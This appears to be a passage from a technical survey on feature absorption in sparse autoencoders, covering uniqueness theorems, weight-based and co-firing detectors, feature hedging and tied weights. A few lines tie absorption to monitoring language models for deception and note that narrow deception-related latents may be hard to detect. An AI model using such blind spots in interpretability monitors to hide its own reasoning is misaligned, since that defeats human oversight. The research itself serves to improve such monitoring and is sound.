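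Later layers provide evidence that the activations alone do not, because two models with identical activations can use them differently. A layer that measures the activation along f₁ gets 1 for both f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so it treats "short" like any other S word. A layer that measures along f₁ − f₂ gets 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₁ + f₂, so it treats "short" and other S words as separate categories. The second ablation of latent 1085 is good evidence that later layers use the shared direction for spelling.

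A later layer may be able to read f₁ without using it. Shi and colleagues describe a result showing that, in suitable random one-layer networks, a linear map can read off whether any two input features are both active. Nobody trained the networks to compute these conjunctions, and nothing downstream uses them. Evidence about whether the model uses f₁ has to come from an intervention or from the later weights. That evidence may be mixed if one part of the model reads f₁ and another responds to "short" as a whole.

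### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning before SAEs existed. The task is to find a set of unknown directions from many data points, each of which is a sparse combination of those directions. The order and scale of the directions are always arbitrary, so a solution is called "unique" if only order and scale can vary.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that the dictionary is unique under fairly general conditions. The directions must be independent enough that the combinations occurring in the data can be told apart, and each combination must occur with sufficiently varied strengths. The combinations must also have the singleton intersection property, which means that, for each feature, the combinations that include it have only that feature in common.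 If all the conditions hold, any equally sparse dictionary of the right size that fits the data closely must match the true one to within an error proportional to the misfit.

Hierarchies break the singleton intersection property because every combination that includes the child also includes its parent, so these combinations share two features instead of one. The property holds in world B, where each feature occurs alone. For the two-worlds activations, the theorem implies that world B is the unique answer if at most one feature can be active per input, but it does not guarantee a unique answer if the limit is two. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a hierarchy that breaks them might still be recoverable from other properties of the data.

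*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a similar condition for SAEs. It requires that, for any feature, two independent inputs can share that feature and no other. It also requires that, for any two features, one input can contain the first and another the second without the two inputs sharing any active features. A child feature and its parent violate both requirements, because every input that contains the child also contains the parent.

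Their definition of success is also weaker than finding the true features. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same decoder directions and activations. They chose this definition because recovery of the true features can't be evaluated without access to them, and they describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovery. Agreement isn't sufficient, because in world A of the two-worlds example every run could converge to the same fully absorbed SAE, which is the solution the loss favours.

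*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves, for its own model of the data, that extreme sparsity can also make features recoverable. The paper offers this as a partial explanation of absorption, since specialised features that rarely overlap are easier to recover than general features that overlap with them. But a parent feature is always at least as common as any of its children, so extreme sparsity is least plausible for the parent, which is the feature most at risk of absorption.

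### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most direct case for a correct dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that each of a model's representations is an exact sum of at most K active features from a dictionary, and that the features' directions are independent enough for their strengths to be recoverable. If the inputs are rich enough, any other dictionary of the same size that describes the same representations needs more than K active features on some input, and a smaller one needs at least 2K. They call the features of the original dictionary atomic.

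"Rich enough" means that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary in all directions. A strict hierarchy doesn't meet this condition, because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for hierarchies. In their model, each feature family has one parent and two children, and whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is active. For families that are common enough, an SAE-like dictionary with the right sparsity and a nearly optimal reconstruction loss contains a separate unit for the parent and for each child, and each unit is active on nearly the right inputs.

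The theorem assumes that the strengths of all active features vary freely between 0 and 1, so it does not contradict the two-worlds example. Peng and colleagues state that this assumption does not follow from the hierarchy. The theorem also guarantees only the correct firing patterns. The child's direction remains ambiguous for the reason given earlier. When strengths vary this freely, d can no longer be positive, but it can take any negative value.

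The assumption seems reasonable for a feature such as "about food", which a text can express to different degrees. It is less obviously true of first letters, because "short" always starts with S to the same degree. The model may still represent this more strongly in some contexts than in others.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training Top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. One prediction was that a parent latent that disappears as SAEs grow should reappear in still larger ones. The table follows the latent that best detects an initial "a" in the Gemini embedding model. For each two-letter prefix, it shows the share of inputs on which that latent fires.

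| Latents in the SAE | Active latents per input (k) | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like absorption. The 2,048-latent SAE has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their decoder directions include a substantial share of the general "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general latent fires on nearly everything again. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k of 128, the dip disappeared, so the main cause seems to be too few active latents rather than too few latents overall.

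This is encouraging evidence that activations can contain enough information to recover a parent's firing pattern. It also goes against the common expectation that larger SAEs only become more fine-grained. But Peng and colleagues described the smaller SAEs' directions using the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true features, so that part of the analysis cannot show that the largest SAE is correct. They also have not yet tested the predictions on the residual stream of a language model, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

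### When two latents count as the same feature

Claims that an SAE has found, lost or recovered a feature depend on a rule for matching latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) compares three such rules. They match latents that have similar decoder directions, that fire on the same inputs with proportional strength, or that have similar effects on the model's output when removed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two kinds of similarity are independent. Even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and fire in perfect proportion.

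These rules can conflict on the two-worlds activations. The SAE that suits world A has decoder directions f₁ and f₂, and the one that suits world B has f₁ and f₁ + f₂. A value of 1 is a perfect match on both scales.

| Pair of latents | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The two main latents | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The two other latents | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The two SAEs' main latents have the same decoder direction but different activations, while their other latents have the same activations but different decoder directions. Whether these other latents have similar effects depends on the later layers. If those layers use f₁ for spelling, the combined latent affects spelling on "short", but its counterpart in the other SAE does not.

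Suvorikova and colleagues also match whole SAEs by dividing each latent's activity among its counterparts in the other SAE. In their model of absorption, the general latent's activity splits between the other SAE's general latent and its absorbing latent, and the absorbing latent's share equals the fraction absorbed. Here that share is 20%, because the general latent fires on 25% of inputs and its activity on 5% of inputs goes to the absorbing latent. This measures absorption without labels, but only if we already know that one of the SAEs is free of it. The calculation measures how the two SAEs differ, and someone who believed in world B could use the same figure to measure the error in the other SAE. Suvorikova and colleagues also assume that the parent's and child's strengths are proportional wherever both occur, and that is the case where activations cannot determine the features.

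### Whether a correct dictionary exists

There may also be no single true set of features for activations to reveal. Suvorikova and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who matched latents across SAEs of different sizes by decoder direction and found no canonical units. If there is no single true set, worlds A and B are two descriptions of one model, just as "rectangle and square" and "oblong and square" are two ways of classifying the same shapes. Whether absorption is a fault would then depend on the purpose, since an unexplained exception matters when monitoring for deception but not when compressing activations.

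Peng and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this view. About 70% of the decoder directions in their 4,096-latent SAEs have a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different data, the figure is 26% to 59%. Such agreement would be surprising if dictionaries were largely arbitrary. This agreement is weaker evidence about absorption, because a fully absorbed pair of latents could persist across SAEs just as a correct pair could.

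The model's computation also limits the choice of description. If later layers use f₁ to spell "short", then a description in which "short" lacks that feature leaves out something the model does, whatever the researcher's purpose. The view that the right description depends on the researcher's purpose is therefore least persuasive for spelling, where the ablation evidence exists. It is more persuasive for a hierarchy whose strengths barely vary and whose parent direction has no known separate use, because calling one dictionary correct in that case seems to express little more than a preference.

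A detector that uses only the SAE and its activations would therefore detect places where a second description is available. It could report that one latent's decoder direction contains much of another's, and that the other latent is silent whenever the first one fires. This is absorption if the silent latent's direction represents a feature that is present in those inputs, and a false alarm if the model is like world B. Independent variation in the activations along the silent latent's direction would strengthen the case for a hidden parent. Evidence that later layers use that direction would support a claim about the model itself.

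If absorption is relative to a purpose, the detector would find latents whose scope is narrower than some concept of interest. It could list candidates without labels, but a person would still have to decide which concept matters before any candidate counted as an error.

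## Looking for absorption in the encoder and decoder weights

In the four-feature experiment, absorption changed only the main latent's encoder and only the child latent's decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this asymmetry to detect absorption, and perhaps to recover the hierarchies among a model's features. They add that an SAE's encoder and decoder may also differ for other reasons.

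A detector based on the weights would need no labels, probe or text. But it would work only if absorption leaves a distinctive pattern in the weights that is large enough to find among thousands of latents.

### The pattern that absorption leaves

The two-feature proof fixes what the pattern should be. The figures below are a calculation from that proof and do not appear in Chanin and colleagues' paper. In the proof, the main latent's encoder and decoder directions are f₁ − d·f₂ and f₁, and the child's are f₂ and f₂ + d·f₁, where d is the degree of absorption. The cosines are therefore:

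- between the two decoder directions, d / √(1 + d²)
- between the two encoder directions, −d / √(1 + d²)
- between each latent's encoder and its own decoder, 1 / √(1 + d²)
- between each latent's encoder and the other latent's decoder, 0

The zero comes from a cancellation: (f₁ − d·f₂) · (f₂ + d·f₁) = d − d = 0.

| Degree of absorption d | Decoder with decoder | Encoder with encoder | Encoder with own decoder |
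|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

As absorption increases, the decoder directions lean towards each other and the encoder directions lean apart by the same amount.

These formulas also seem to describe partial absorption well. In one toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, with a variance of 0.1. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the main latent at 0.22. If the child's decoder direction has length one, its latent should fire at √(1 + d²), so 1.27 implies a d of about 0.78. The main latent should then fire at 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, which matches the experiment. It should fire at 0.12 when the parent's strength is 0.9, and not fire when the strength is 0.75, and the experiment showed both. The cosine between the two decoder directions should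 be about 0.62.

The same calculation for the experiment in which the child sometimes appeared alone gives a d of about 0.33 and a decoder cosine of about 0.3. So a detector based on the weights could in principle find partial absorption, which the ablation metric does not count.

However, the weights of a single pair do not show which latent tracks the parent, because the pattern is the same for both. If both decoder directions have length one, the two encoder vectors also have equal length, and swapping the latents changes none of the cosines. Firing rates would often help. In the four-feature experiment, the main latent fires on 20% of inputs and the child's latent on 5%. But if the child accompanies the parent more than half the time, a fully absorbing latent fires more often than the main one, so choosing the latent with the higher firing rate would give the wrong answer.

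### The same pattern without absorption

An encoder like this is also the correct way to read two directions that overlap. Suppose an activation is a mixture x₁D₁ + x₂D₂ of two decoder directions, and the SAE has to recover x₁ and x₂. Measuring the activation along D₁ gives x₁ plus some of x₂, because D₁ and D₂ overlap. To get x₁ alone, the encoder needs a direction e₁ that satisfies

e₁ · D₁ = 1 and e₁ · D₂ = 0

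and it needs a matching direction e₂ for x₂. In linear algebra, e₁ and e₂ are the dual basis of D₁ and D₂. The encoder in the absorption proof meets these conditions exactly, for every value of d. Once the decoder directions are fixed, it is the only encoder within their plane that recovers every mixture correctly.

The same weights can arise without a feature hierarchy. For example, a model might have two features that occur independently, one along f₁ and one along (f₁ + f₂)/√2. An SAE that learns both correctly has those two decoder directions, and its encoder directions are f₁ − f₂ and f₂. A fully absorbed SAE has the same four directions. In the two-worlds example the activations were also identical, but here they differ because the two independent features sometimes occur together. A detector that uses only the weights is therefore more limited than one that also uses the activations.

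Anthropic's researchers noticed such offsets in their early SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that differed in a way that reduced crosstalk between them. The researchers regarded this as useful extra capacity. In the toy experiments, the same kind of offset accompanies absorption, which is a fault. Either interpretation could be right, depending on the pair of latents.

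A latent's encoder direction can also differ from its decoder direction without any second latent. If the decoder direction is D and the rest of the activation varies with covariance matrix Σ, the best linear measurement of the latent lies along Σ⁻¹D, a standard result in signal detection. For example, if D lies at 45 degrees to two axes and the background variance is four times as large along one axis as along the other, the best encoder direction has a cosine of only 0.86 with D, because it gives less weight to the noisier axis.

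Spare latents are another possible cause. In a toy experiment with four independent features and eight latents, one latent came to represent two of the features together, and the latents for the individual features did not fire when it did. This looks very much like absorption, but neither feature is the parent of the other.

### How asymmetric real latents are

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study latents through their weights, treating the encoder and decoder directions as separate parts of each latent. They measured the cosine between the two directions across the layers of two public SAE collections. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the layer average is about 0.8, but it drops to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, it is well below the Gemma values at every depth. An early replication of Anthropic's SAE work found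 a median cosine of 0.5.

Large asymmetries are therefore normal. In the two-feature calculation, a cosine of 0.8 would correspond to a d of 0.75, and a cosine of 0.55 is lower than even complete absorption of one child could produce. This does not mean that most latents are heavily absorbed, because the calculation gives the parent and child equal strength.

In real cases the child's own content seems to be much stronger than the parent. Latent 1085, the absorbing latent for "short", has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction. If the child is s times as strong as the parent, the formulas above still hold with d/s in place of d. The squares of the decoder cosine and of each latent's own encoder-decoder cosine always sum to 1, so a decoder cosine of 0.12 implies an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.993. The main latent's encoder needs only a small negative component along "short" to keep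 the latent from activating, because the "short" direction is so strong when the word is present.

A main latent with many absorbed children would be more asymmetric, because its encoder needs a negative component for each of them. If the children's own directions are perpendicular and each child's latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the main one, nearly 40 fully absorbed children would lower the main latent's encoder-decoder cosine to 0.8, and nearly 160 would lower it to 0.55. A very general latent might have that many, but it is hard to believe that the average one does. Most of the measured asymmetry probably has other causes, so a low encoder-decoder cosine is weak evidence of absorption.

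A comparison across layers also suggests that absorption is not the main source of asymmetry. Liu and Deng found much greater asymmetry in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B than in later ones. If absorption were the main source, we would expect some trend by layer in absorption rates too, but Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious one in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the absorption rates cover only first letters in layers 0 to 17.

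### Searching 134 million pairs

A detector could instead look for the pairwise pattern, and checking all 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 latents is feasible. Liu and Deng do something comparable in Gemma 2 9B, where they score how strongly each latent would attend to every other latent in the next layer's attention heads. This requires scoring about 268 million ordered pairs per head.

False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time. The cosine between random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so many of the 134 million pairs will overlap noticeably by chance.

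| Decoder cosine above | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 million |
| 0.07 | 52,000 |
| 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | practically none |

Absorbing latents usually have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, and detection is nearly hopeless at the low end of that range and nearly easy at the high end. Without a probe, the detector would have to use the main latent's decoder direction instead, which could make the cosine lower or higher. Latent 6510 has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, and latent 1085 has a cosine of about 0.12. If the two latents share only the probe direction, the cosine between them is about 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07. If latent 1085 supplies everything that latent 6510 normally adds to the reconstruction, the cosine is about 0.2, because latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. A cosine of 0.07 would be too low to distinguish the pair from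 tens of thousands of others, but 0.2 would be clearly above chance.

Using the encoder weights as well makes chance much less of a problem, because an absorbed pair should have a negative encoder cosine as well as a positive decoder cosine. Suppose each latent's encoder has a cosine of 0.8 with its own decoder and is otherwise random. When two decoders overlap by chance, their encoder cosine then tends to have the same sign as their decoder cosine. We would expect fewer than one of the 134 million pairs to have a decoder cosine above 0.05 and an encoder cosine below −0.05. A detector that uses both matrices could therefore find quite weak absorption, if chance were the only source of false alarms.

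But many decoder cosines in a trained SAE could exceed 0.12 for reasons that don't apply to random directions. Related concepts may share part of their direction because the model represents them similarly. Feature splitting also produces related latents, such as the two for capital and lowercase L. Spare latents can duplicate one another or represent combinations.

Offsetting the encoder is also most useful for these non-random pairs. An SAE cannot do this perfectly for every pair, because 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions have no exact dual basis. If each latent's encoder reads its own decoder direction at full strength, its typical overlap with the other decoder directions must be at least 0.019, almost as large as for random directions. Training presumably reduces the overlaps that cause the largest errors, which would include overlaps between related features as well as absorbed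 ones. So the combined test removes chance pairs effectively but may keep most of the pairs that make detection difficult.

Meta-SAEs, a method by Bussmann and colleagues, could search for shared directions without comparing pairs. The method trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. In one case, it broke a latent for "Einstein" into components that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Chanin and colleagues are hopeful about extending it, mainly to reduce absorption, but it could also help to detect absorption. A parent direction that makes up a small part of fifty latents should be easier to find from all fifty together than from any one pair.

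Finding "starts with E" inside the "Einstein" latent would still not show that a separate "starts with E" latent does not activate on that word. The second SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so it might absorb some of the components it is meant to separate.

### Tied weights

If absorption requires an asymmetry between encoder and decoder, forcing the two to be equal (tying the weights) should prevent it. Suppose a tied SAE had the decoder directions of complete absorption, f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. On the input f₁ + f₂, which has both features, the main latent would fire at 1 and the child's latent at 1.41, so the reconstruction would be 2f₁ + f₂. That contains twice as much of the parent as the input does, so absorption increases the reconstruction error in a tied SAE.

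Toy experiments confirm this. A tied SAE recovers all the true features on the four-feature data with a hierarchy. It also recovers all ten features when they share nine dimensions, so that every pair overlaps slightly, although the reconstruction is no longer perfect. When there are more latents than features, the tied SAE leaves the extra latents unused instead of learning combinations of features.

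Tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, still showed absorption or something very similar. One likely reason is that these SAEs have fewer latents than the model has features, while the successful toy SAEs had at least as many latents as features.

A toy experiment with twenty features and five latents shows how this can happen. The SAE normally learned the five features that contributed most to the reconstruction. When two of those five could occur only with a less important parent feature, the tied SAE mixed part of the parent into both of their latents. It also gave each of these two latents a negative component of the other child feature, which compensates for the parent being counted twice when both latents fire.

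The latents are wrong here, although this is not absorption in the strict sense, because the parent has no latent of its own that could fail to fire. A weight-based detector would miss the fault. The encoder and decoder are equal by construction, so there is no asymmetry between them, and the negative components kept the latents' directions perpendicular, so the decoder cosines looked ideal.

Early SAEs often used tied weights, but most researchers abandoned them because untied SAEs represent the same activations with fewer active latents. If some of that sparsity comes from absorption, tying the weights may be less of a disadvantage than it appears, but it is unclear how much of the difference absorption explains.

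### Telling hedging from absorption

The five-latent result closely resembles feature hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes in detail. In feature hedging, a latent that should represent only one of two correlated features also represents part of the other, because reconstructing both imperfectly produces less squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

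Their simplest example uses an SAE with a single latent. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, and the child is present on a fifth of those and no others. The latent's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. A short calculation that ignores the offsets and the sparsity penalty gives nearly the same result. Under those simplifications, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), which records how often each feature occurs and how often they occur together. Its components are in the ratio 1 to 0.24.

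A stronger L1 penalty does not remove the hedging here. The child occurs only when the parent does, so including it in the encoder never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. When the features were correlated but the child could occur alone, a strong enough penalty did remove the hedging. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty again made no difference.

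For a parent and child, the two faults compare as follows.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | reconstruction error with too few latents |
| Relation between the features | hierarchy, at least approximately | any correlation |
| Child's latent | exists and carries the parent's direction | does not exist |
| Child's direction in the main latent's encoder | negative | positive |
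| Child's direction in the main latent's decoder | absent | positive |
| Gets worse in | wider SAEs | narrower SAEs |

If the child's direction were known, the signs would easily distinguish the two faults. But in hedging the child has no latent, so the SAE contains no direction to compare with the main latent, and a search over pairs of latents cannot detect hedging.

To get around this, Chanin and colleagues add latents to a trained SAE and continue training. If an existing latent had taken on part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measure how much the old decoder directions change along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE that trains on the same text without added latents. They subtract the change expected along the same number of random directions. They use the decoder because absorption should leave the parent's decoder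 unchanged, so a change there points to hedging.

They applied this measure to SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, adding 64 latents to each. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE had some. In a separate case study, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to track CSS scripts (style files) in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction tracks "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to such files and other resources. The two latents look like a real parent and child, and the method found them without labels.

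A similar experiment could look for absorption by tracking changes in the parent's encoder. If the new latent represents a child, the parent's encoder should acquire a negative component along the child's direction while the parent's decoder stays the same. Chanin and colleagues predict this change but do not use it as a detector. It would show which latent is the parent, because the existing latent changes when the child's latent is added. But an encoder would also change this way if the new latent represented an unrelated feature with an overlapping direction, because the change would reduce crosstalk. The extra training also takes a lot of compute. For the hedging measurements, both copies of each SAE trained on another 250 million tokens.

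Hedging can also partly hide absorption, because the two have opposite effects on the main latent's encoder. This matters most for Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct each activation from small subsets of their latents as well as from the full set. The small subsets discourage absorption, because a main latent with exceptions reconstructs poorly without the absorbing latents. But each subset acts like a narrow SAE, so it encourages hedging.

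In a toy model with one parent and three children, Chanin and colleagues varied the weight given to the small subset in the training loss. With no weight on it, the parent's encoder had negative components along the children, and with a very large weight it had positive ones. At a weight of 0.25, absorption and hedging nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect. They also found that a single weight cannot always balance the two for every parent and child. Some latents may therefore have mostly absorption and others mostly hedging, even if the encoder and decoder look well aligned on average.

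### What a weight-based detector would need to add

The weights could still help produce a shortlist. Selecting pairs with a positive decoder cosine and a negative encoder cosine would reduce the 134 million pairs to those with a systematic relationship, without choosing in advance which concepts to test. To set a threshold, a researcher would need to know how often correctly learned features in a real SAE show the same pattern. Random directions greatly underestimate this rate, and it can't be determined from the measured encoder-decoder cosines because each describes a single latent rather than a pair.

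Identifying absorption within the shortlist requires activations. One informal proposal is to rank passages twice for each latent, once by its encoder direction and once by its decoder direction. Passages that score highly only on the decoder direction would be candidates for absorption. This works in the two-feature proof with complete absorption, where an input with both features scores 1 along the main latent's decoder direction and 0 along its encoder direction, so the method correctly marks it as a miss.

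The proposal fails for the two independent features with overlapping directions. An input that contains only the second feature scores 0.71 along the first latent's decoder direction and 0 along its encoder direction, but the first latent should not fire on that input. Measuring how often the two latents fire together would distinguish this case from absorption, because independent features sometimes occur on the same input, whereas a fully absorbed main latent never fires alongside the latent that absorbed it.

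## Looking for absorption in firing patterns

Recording which latents fire on each token of a large corpus can rule out some of the false alarms from a weights-only search. But a hierarchy normally shows up as a child's latent that fires only when its parent's latent does. Complete absorption removes this pattern, because the parent's latent no longer fires when the child's does.

### Co-firing before and after absorption

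In the four-feature experiment, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. If each latent matches its feature, the two latents fire together on 5% of inputs. Two unrelated latents with the same rates would fire together on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of inputs. Dividing the observed rate by the rate expected under independence gives a co-firing ratio:

ratio = share of inputs on which both fire / (share for the first × share for the second)

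| Pair of latents | First fires on | Second fires on | Both fire on | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child, no absorption | 25% | 5% | 5% | 1.25% | 4 |
| Parent and child, partial absorption | 25% | 5% | 5% | 1.25% | 4 |
| Unrelated features | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1 |
| Parent and child, complete absorption | 20% | 5% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

A search for latents that fire together more than chance predicts would therefore rank a completely absorbed pair below a pair picked at random.

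This is a problem for the usual way of finding hierarchies in an SAE. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the usual criterion activation coverage:

coverage = number of tokens on which both latents fire / number of tokens on which the child's latent fires

Two latents count as parent and child if their coverage exceeds a threshold. In the example, coverage is 1 without absorption, 0.25 for unrelated features and 0 under complete absorption. A map of an SAE's hierarchies based on coverage would therefore omit the absorbed links. It might place latents for many S words under latent 6510, the main "starts with S" latent, but it would leave out the "short" latent.

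More elaborate ways of organising the same records have the same limitation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each concept as a set of inputs and builds a hierarchy based on which firing sets contain which others. After complete absorption, the main latent and the absorbing latent never fire on the same input, so the hierarchy places neither under the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also warn that such a hierarchy reflects the activation patterns the SAE learned, which may not match human meanings.

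### Latents that never fire together

Looking for pairs with a ratio of 0 instead would mostly turn up pairs that have nothing to do with absorption. A latent for "short" and a latent for "table" never fire together, because no token is both words. If 1,600 of an SAE's latents each tracked a different word, they would form about 1.3 million such pairs. Children of the same parent also tend not to fire together. In the SAEs that Cao and colleagues trained, they fired together less than 3% of the time on average.

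Removing pairs in which both latents respond to a single word would help, but would still leave many false alarms. For example, the "starts with S" latent correctly never fires on "table". With one latent per letter and 1,600 word latents, there are 41,600 letter-word pairs. Each word starts with only one letter, so at least 40,000 of these pairs should never fire together, and at most 1,600 could be cases of absorption.

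The SAE's design can also stop a latent from firing. In a Top-k SAE, a latent with a positive encoder score still outputs zero if k others score higher, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. A detector can check for this by reading the scores before the SAE discards any. In the two-feature proof, complete absorption lowers the main latent's score to zero, whereas rank interference leaves it positive.

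In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold can make partial absorption look complete. If a main latent's score is 0.22 and its threshold is 0.3, its output is zero. Here too, the score before the threshold would show that the absorption was only partial.

### How much text a zero requires

Two latents may also fail to fire together because both are rare. Suppose one fires on 1 token in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 100,000. If they are unrelated, they should fire together about once in a billion tokens, so a sample of that size would still have a 37% chance of containing no co-firings. Three billion tokens would reduce this chance to 5% (e⁻³), because three co-firings would be expected. By comparison, Cao and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens.

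Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a search over all 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 latents. If every pair were unrelated, the search would produce 6.7 million false alarms. To bring the expected number below one, the sample would have to be large enough that each pair would be expected to fire together about 19 times by chance.

| First latent fires on | Second latent fires on | Tokens for 3 expected co-firings | Tokens for 19 |
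|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 | 240 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million | 19 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 billion | 19 billion |

These figures assume tokens are independent. In real text, a latent tends to fire repeatedly in one document and then not at all in the next hundred, so the true requirements are higher.

The amount of text is therefore not a serious obstacle for very general main latents, such as those for first letters. It is a much bigger obstacle for a narrow parent with even narrower children, and latents for a type of deception and its variants could easily fit that description.

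An intact hierarchy is far easier to confirm. If the two latents in the last row were a correctly learned parent and child, they would fire together on 1 token in 100,000, 10,000 times the chance rate. A sample of 300,000 tokens would contain about three co-firings, which is strong evidence of a relationship. Ordinary samples of text are therefore large enough to confirm hierarchies that an SAE has learned well, but may be too small to distinguish an absorbed pair from two rare, unrelated latents.

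Firing statistics may also need correcting for the size of each concept family. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues first planned to score latents one prompt at a time, but found that the scores mostly reflected how many children each family had, so they switched to a measure based on decoder directions. They use "absorption" in a different sense, but a co-firing measure that pools large and small families could have the same problem.

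Even with unlimited text, a co-occurrence count of zero shows only that two latents exclude each other. It would be more informative alongside evidence that they have the same effect on the model's output.

### Dips in the main latent's strength

Partial absorption leaves more evidence in the firing records because the main latent still fires alongside the child's latent. Chanin and colleagues produced partial absorption in two variations of the four-feature experiment, and the table compares sample firings from both.

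| Variation | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying parent strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

Chanin and colleagues explain the weak firing in the first variation as a correction. The absorbing latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed proportion, so it cannot follow changes in the parent's strength. When the parent is strong enough, the main latent fires weakly to make up the difference. The sparsity penalty is still lower than if the features were kept separate, since the two latents' activations add up to 1.49 instead of 2.

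A detector could use this by first finding pairs with high coverage and then checking whether the main latent fires more weakly when the other latent is active. This needs much less text than showing that two latents never fire together. Suppose the main latent's strength usually varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 and falls by a third when the child's latent fires, as in the second variation. About 30 co-firings would then be enough to detect the drop, even in a search over all 134 million pairs. A child's latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would reach that number in about three million tokens.

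The method would miss the most severe cases. In a similar toy experiment where the child sometimes occurred alone, the main latent fired at 0.61 when both features were present, but did not fire at all when the sparsity penalty was four times as large. Dips should therefore be most useful in SAEs with weaker sparsity pressure, where absorption is more likely to be partial.

Dips also have other causes. The model may represent the parent less strongly on some inputs. For example, "about food" might be weaker in a text that mentions cinnamon only once. Two nearly identical latents may share a feature. An unrelated feature can also lower the main latent's activation, by about a fifth if it is ten times as strong as the parent and has a cosine of −0.02 with the main latent's encoder direction.

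Cao and colleagues describe a real case that this detector would probably get wrong. Latent 1343 in one of their SAEs fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly whenever latent 15275 does, which responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The pair has perfect coverage and a large dip, so it looks like partial absorption, although the two concepts are unrelated.

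Projecting the activation onto the main latent's decoder direction could help separate some of these cases. The predictions below follow from the two-feature formulas.

| Situation when the other latent fires | Main latent's activation | Projection onto its decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Partial absorption | falls | stays the same |
| The model represents the parent more weakly | falls | falls |
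| Independent features with overlapping directions | stays the same | rises |

In the second variation, the main latent's activation falls to 0.67, but the projection stays at 1.00 because the parent is still fully present. But on "Republican", the projection onto the "time" direction should also be low, unless other features add to it.

The test cannot resolve the ambiguity described earlier, in which the parent really is weaker and an overlap in the child's direction exactly makes up the difference. That would be a coincidence for any one pair, but a search over millions of pairs could turn up some.

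### Written descriptions as labels

Another approach is to describe what a latent responds to, and then look for text that fits the description but does not activate the latent. Language models already write such descriptions on a large scale. In the standard test that Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. It then uses the description to predict which passages will activate the latent in a new set that mixes activating passages with random ones.

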